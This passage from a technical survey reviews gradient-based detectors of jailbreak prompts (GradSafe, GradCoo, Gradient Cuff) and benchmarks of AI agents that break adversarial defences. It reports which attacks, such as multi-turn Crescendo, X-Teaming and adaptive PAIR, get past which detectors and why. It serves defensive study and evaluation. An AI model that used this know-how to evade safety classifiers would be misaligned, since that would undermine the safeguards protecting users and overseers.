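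Orthogonal PGD was the weaker attack here. At the same budget and false positive rate, it left RLT with a robust accuracy of 33.7%. A designer who relied on it alone would have overestimated the detector's robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

The paper's comparison with older detectors has a related problem. It lists DLA's robust accuracy as 62.6% at a budget of 0.01, which corresponds to the 37% success rate of orthogonal PGD in Bryniarski and colleagues' tests. Their selective version of the attack succeeded 83% of the time, which lowers DLA's robust accuracy to 17%.

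RLT did much better when it protected an adversarially trained classifier. The combination kept a robust accuracy of 93% to 94% at a false positive rate of 5%. By Tramèr's calculation, this implies an accuracy at 4/255 of about 88% minus the classifier's error rate on clean images, which is often 10% or more for such networks. That accuracy would be close to that of the best classifiers of 2021, so the result is plausible. However, the detector's designers produced the result themselves, and they leave stronger searches and repeated restarts to future work.

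### AI agents as attackers

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own careful analysis. By 2025, language models could do part of this work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that gives an AI agent the code of a defence and 1,000 images to alter within a fixed limit. The agent succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

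The benchmark has 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. Like a human attacker, the agent gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends this to an iterative attack. In March 2025, the strongest agent on the research code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form. It made 22 differentiable, found a working FGSM attack on 13, and broke 11. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model.

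Four months later, the published version of the benchmark had higher scores:

| Agent | Research code | Simplified code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Carlini and colleagues take the gap between the two columns as a sign that real research code is much harder to attack than exercises. Some of the difficulty in the March tests came from outdated software rather than the strength of the defences. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not have.

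The agents' failures are also poor evidence that a defence is sound. In the March tests, none of the models broke the honeypot defence, which Bryniarski and colleagues had evaded on every image. Every model did break BAARD, a detector from 2023, and one cut the accuracy of the original Sabre from 99.8% to 3.1%. The agents often got stuck when a defence's gradients could be computed but did not guide the attack. They would probably have the same problem with DA3G, whose gradients can nearly vanish. The benchmark does not include DA3G or any other detector that reads parameter gradients.

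Agents have improved much since these tests, so the 2025 scores probably understate what they can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that could build on a library of earlier methods devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing attacks. Without the library, the agents did significantly worse.

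## 2024 to 2026: using gradients to detect hostile prompts to language models

A jailbreak prompt is written to make a chat model answer a harmful request that it was trained to refuse. Since 2024, researchers have tried to detect such prompts with gradients. GradSafe compares the direction of a prompt's parameter gradient with that of known unsafe prompts. Gradient Cuff estimates how abruptly the model switches between answering and refusing when its input changes slightly. In later comparisons, GradSafe missed most attacks. Gradient Cuff caught more, but it was slow and flagged many harmless prompts.

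### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 detector set-ups against nine attacks on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran six of these attacks on the same model and added its own detector. The table gives the share of hostile prompts that got past each detector, and the delay and memory each one added in the 2026 test.

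| Detector | Let through, nine attacks (2025) | Let through, six attacks (2026) | Delay | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 62.9% | 3.2 s | 50.6 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 7.7% | 39.8 s | 1.8 GB |
| Token Highlighter | not tested | 7.6% | 27.8 s | 29.3 GB |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 24.1% | 11.9 s | 15.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | not tested | 2.5% | 0.8 s | 0.6 GB |

Token Highlighter, from the same group as Gradient Cuff, uses gradients to find the words that most push the model to comply, then weakens their effect. The last two detectors, GuardReasoner and SelfGrader, use no gradients. GuardReasoner is a separate language model that reasons about whether a prompt is harmful. SelfGrader asks a model to grade the prompt and computes a score from the probability of each possible grade. SelfGrader's designers ran the tests in which it leads.

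GradSafe blocked more than a third of the hostile prompts, but most of those would have failed anyway. In the 2025 test, 23.7% of attacks succeeded without a detector, 22.4% with GradSafe, and 14.8% with Gradient Cuff. In the 2026 test, the rates were 10.0%, 9.8%, and 2.4%.

The two results for Gradient Cuff differ mainly because of one attack, ActorAttack. Wang and colleagues found that 64.8% of its prompts got through, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.3%. Both used 600 prompts from the same collection, and neither paper explains the difference. On the other five attacks that both papers tested, the results differ by at most about seven percentage points.

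Gradient Cuff also had the highest false positive rate of the 13 set-ups, wrongly flagging 8.3% of a set of ordinary instructions. On another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it missed 50.3% of hostile prompts and added 81 seconds of delay, while GradSafe ran out of memory.

### How prompts differ from images

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but text is made of tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. The model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient with respect to an embedding shows which direction would help the attacker, but a small step in that direction usually doesn't land on another token's embedding. Attackers therefore can't apply PGD directly and have to choose among whole tokens or rewrite the text. This makes the search harder, so a failed adaptive attack is even weaker evidence that a detector works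 than it is with images.

Jailbreak prompts also have no small perturbation budget. An altered picture of a whale must still look like a whale for the label "turtle" to be wrong. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt has no original to preserve, and can translate the request or spread it over several messages. Researchers therefore can't report a detector's performance within a fixed budget. They also can't use Tramèr's method of checking a detection claim against the best robust classifiers, because it compares results at half the budget.

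Test sets of hostile prompts often include harmful questions asked without any disguise, so a detector may score well by recognising harmful subjects rather than attempts to get around a refusal.

The missing label remains a problem for language models. A language model's loss measures how improbable the model finds a given text, so the defender has to supply a reply before computing the loss. GradSafe uses a fixed reply, which plays the same role as the confounding labels used with image classifiers. Gradient Cuff uses the model's own answers instead, but has to generate many of them.

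### GradSafe: the direction of the gradient for "Sure"

Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) based *GradSafe* on the observation that unsafe prompts produce similar gradients in some parts of a model when the defender pairs them with the reply "Sure". They suggest that the gradients share a direction because making the model comply with any unsafe prompt would require undoing its safety training.

To set up GradSafe, the defender needs only two safe and two unsafe prompts:

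1. The defender pairs each prompt with "Sure" and computes the parameter gradient of the loss on that reply.
2. GradSafe cuts the gradient of each weight matrix into rows and columns. For Llama-2-7B, this gives about 2.5 million slices.
3. For each slice, it averages the two unsafe gradients to get a reference direction $g_s$.
4. It keeps the slices where the unsafe prompts' average cosine with the reference exceeds the safe prompts' by more than 1.

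About 200,000 slices pass this test. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a slice passes only if the safe prompts' gradients point away from the unsafe reference on average. For a new prompt $x$, GradSafe computes the mean cosine over the set $S$ of selected slices:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \cos\left(\nabla_{\theta_s} L(x, \text{"Sure"}),\; g_s\right)$$

It flags the prompt if the score exceeds 0.25. The method is similar to Gradient Similarity, but it uses a few hostile examples as the reference instead of clean training images.

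Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on the chat version of Llama-2-7B. On XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe short questions, it caught 95% of the unsafe ones. Its precision of 0.856 implies that it wrongly flagged about 32 safe questions, or 13%. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, it caught 67% of the unsafe ones, and a quarter of the prompts it flagged were safe. Its average precision, the measure also used for R2-AD2, was 0.936 on XSTest and 0.755 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained on about 10,000 examples to detect unsafe text, scored 0.889 on XSTest and 0.635 on ToxicChat.

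Average precision on ToxicChat fell to 0.633 when Xie and colleagues used the whole gradient as a single vector instead of selecting slices. It rose to 0.816 when they trained a logistic regression on the cosines, using ToxicChat's training set.

Some evidence supports the explanation based on safety training. On the version of Llama 2 without that training, average precision on XSTest was only 0.574, compared with 0.44 for guessing.

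The "compliance response" doesn't have to express compliance, despite the name. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" still gave an average precision of 0.914. If the model can only comply or refuse, making one reply more likely makes the other less likely, so the gradients for the two replies point in opposite directions. The reference direction also reverses, so the cosine stays the same. Average precision was much lower with the reply "I", at 0.687, perhaps because "I" can begin either kind of answer.

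GradSafe needs one backward pass per prompt and does not require the model to generate any text. But a full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which helps explain the memory use in the 2026 comparison. Xie and colleagues did not test GradSafe against an adaptive attacker.

### GradCoo: ignoring the sign

In *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that cosine similarity gives too much weight to whether gradient entries have the same sign. Their detector, GradCoo, rescales the gradient in each component of the model and removes the signs. It then computes the gradient's dot product with an unsafe reference, $s_u$, and with a safe reference, $s_s$, and averages the ratio $s_u / (s_u + s_s)$ over all components.

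Using the same model and datasets as GradSafe, GradCoo raised average precision from 0.936 to 0.955 on XSTest and from 0.755 to 0.789 on ToxicChat. On XSTest, GradCoo caught 92.5% of unsafe questions and wrongly flagged about 23 of the 250 safe ones. GPT-4, simply asked to label each question as safe or unsafe, caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 27.

When Yang and colleagues kept the signs, GradCoo's average precision on XSTest fell to 0.575. They take this as evidence that signs mislead the detector, but the drop may come from the formula, because the ratio makes sense only for positive numbers. Two similar cases can give very different ratios: it is 5 when $s_u = 0.5$ and $s_s = -0.4$, but −4 when $s_u = 0.4$ and $s_s = -0.5$. GradSafe keeps the signs, and its average precision was only 0.019 lower than GradCoo's.

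Two other successors are SafeQuant, which stores gradients at lower numerical precision, and Gradient-Controlled Decoding, which uses both an accepting and a refusing reply as references.

### GradSafe in real conversations

The newest test, from September 2026, concerns attacks spread over several messages. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) applied GradSafe to the user's messages in groups of one or more and used the highest score in each conversation. This requires one backward pass per message. Minghong Fang, one of GradSafe's creators, took part in the study, so it isn't fully independent.

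One test of GradSafe used Llama-3.1-8B and 537 hostile conversations written by people. With groups of three messages, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from another language model, but only 0.76 when they came from WildChat, a collection of real chats. The threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations also wrongly flagged 91% of the real ones. Most of the artificial conversations had only two user messages and covered simple subjects such as cooking, so they were unusually easy to recognise as harmless.

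But the WildChat test may be too harsh. Sheta and Masoudi treated all 2,000 real conversations as harmless, although a manual check had found jailbreak templates among them. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.45 on the same data, slightly worse than guessing, which also suggests that many of the conversations looked unsafe.

Scoring each message separately worked best, with an AUC of 0.81. It caught 51% of the hostile conversations at a false positive rate of 10%. Adding earlier messages made the results worse, probably because harmless text pulls the gradient away from the unsafe direction.

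GradSafe failed against Crescendo, an automated attack that approaches its goal gradually. On 149 successful Crescendo conversations, the AUC was 0.50, equivalent to chance, with single messages. With groups of three, it was 0.31, meaning the attacks tended to score lower than ordinary chats. Crescendo wasn't designed to evade GradSafe, but the harmful content mostly appears in the model's replies, which this version of GradSafe doesn't examine.

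On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC never exceeded 0.59, even against the human-written conversations, although Sheta and Masoudi selected new slices for that model. Yang and colleagues had reported good results for GradCoo on the same model, but only on XSTest's short questions.

### Gradient Cuff: the slope of refusal

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) uses the fact that a model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. It defines the refusal loss of a prompt as the probability that the model does not refuse, and estimates this probability by generating $N$ responses and computing the share $f$ that contain no phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

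This loss has no usable derivative, because generating text and searching it for phrases are discrete steps. Gradient Cuff therefore estimates the gradient without backpropagation. It adds the same random vector $u_i$, scaled by a small number $\mu$, to the embedding of every token in the prompt, and measures how $f$ changes. After $P$ such trials, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{f(e + \mu u_i) - f(e)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

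where $e$ stands for the prompt's embeddings. This is an estimate of an input gradient, whereas GradSafe uses a parameter gradient.

If the model answers a request for a cake recipe every time, with or without the random changes, all the differences are zero, and so is the estimated gradient. A jailbreak prompt might get an answer nine times out of ten, but only twice out of ten after a random change. With $\mu = 0.02$, that trial contributes −0.7 / 0.02 = −35 times its random vector, which makes the estimate large.

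Gradient Cuff rejects a prompt if the model refuses it in more than half of the first $N$ answers. Otherwise, it estimates the gradient and rejects the prompt if the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold. The defender sets this threshold for each model using harmless prompts.

The estimate may be a poor measure of the slope at a single point. For one attack on Llama 2, both the median and the 75th percentile of the norm were exactly 1,013.24. This looks like the estimate's maximum, reached when every random change completely reverses the model's behaviour. A norm at this maximum shows only that the behaviour is unstable under noise.

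Hu and colleagues tested two chat models on 100 harmless prompts and on six attacks, each based on 100 harmful instructions. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of a separate set of harmless prompts would be flagged. In the table, the models' own refusals count as detections.

| Model | Caught by first step alone | Caught by both steps | False positive rate, both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 69.8% | 88.3% | 2.2% |
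| Vicuna-7B | 29.6% | 74.3% | 3.4% |

The gradient therefore contributed most on Vicuna, which refused less often on its own. With only 100 harmless prompts, each one wrongly flagged raises the false positive rate by one percentage point.

With $N = P = 10$, Gradient Cuff generates up to $N(P+1) = 110$ answers per prompt, or only ten if the first step rejects the prompt. Hu and colleagues ran many of them in parallel, which kept the average time on Vicuna to 4.59 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds without the detector. Memory use rose from 26 to 42 GB.

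They also tested adaptive versions of three attacks. The table gives the share of hostile prompts rejected.

| Attack | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, adaptive | Vicuna, ordinary | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 77.0% | 77.8% | 69.4% | 35.6% |
| TAP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| GCG | 98.8% | 98.6% | 89.2% | 88.0% |

Only PAIR on Vicuna became much more successful. The adaptive version of GCG reduced the estimated gradient, but usually not below the threshold. Hu and colleagues conclude that Gradient Cuff is robust to this attack, but the search may have missed prompts that would have worked. In the 2025 comparison, X-Teaming, an attack that adjusts to the system's responses over several messages, got 71% of its attempts past Gradient Cuff on Llama 3. It drew out a fully harmful answer in 64% of attempts, compared with 91% when the model had no detector.
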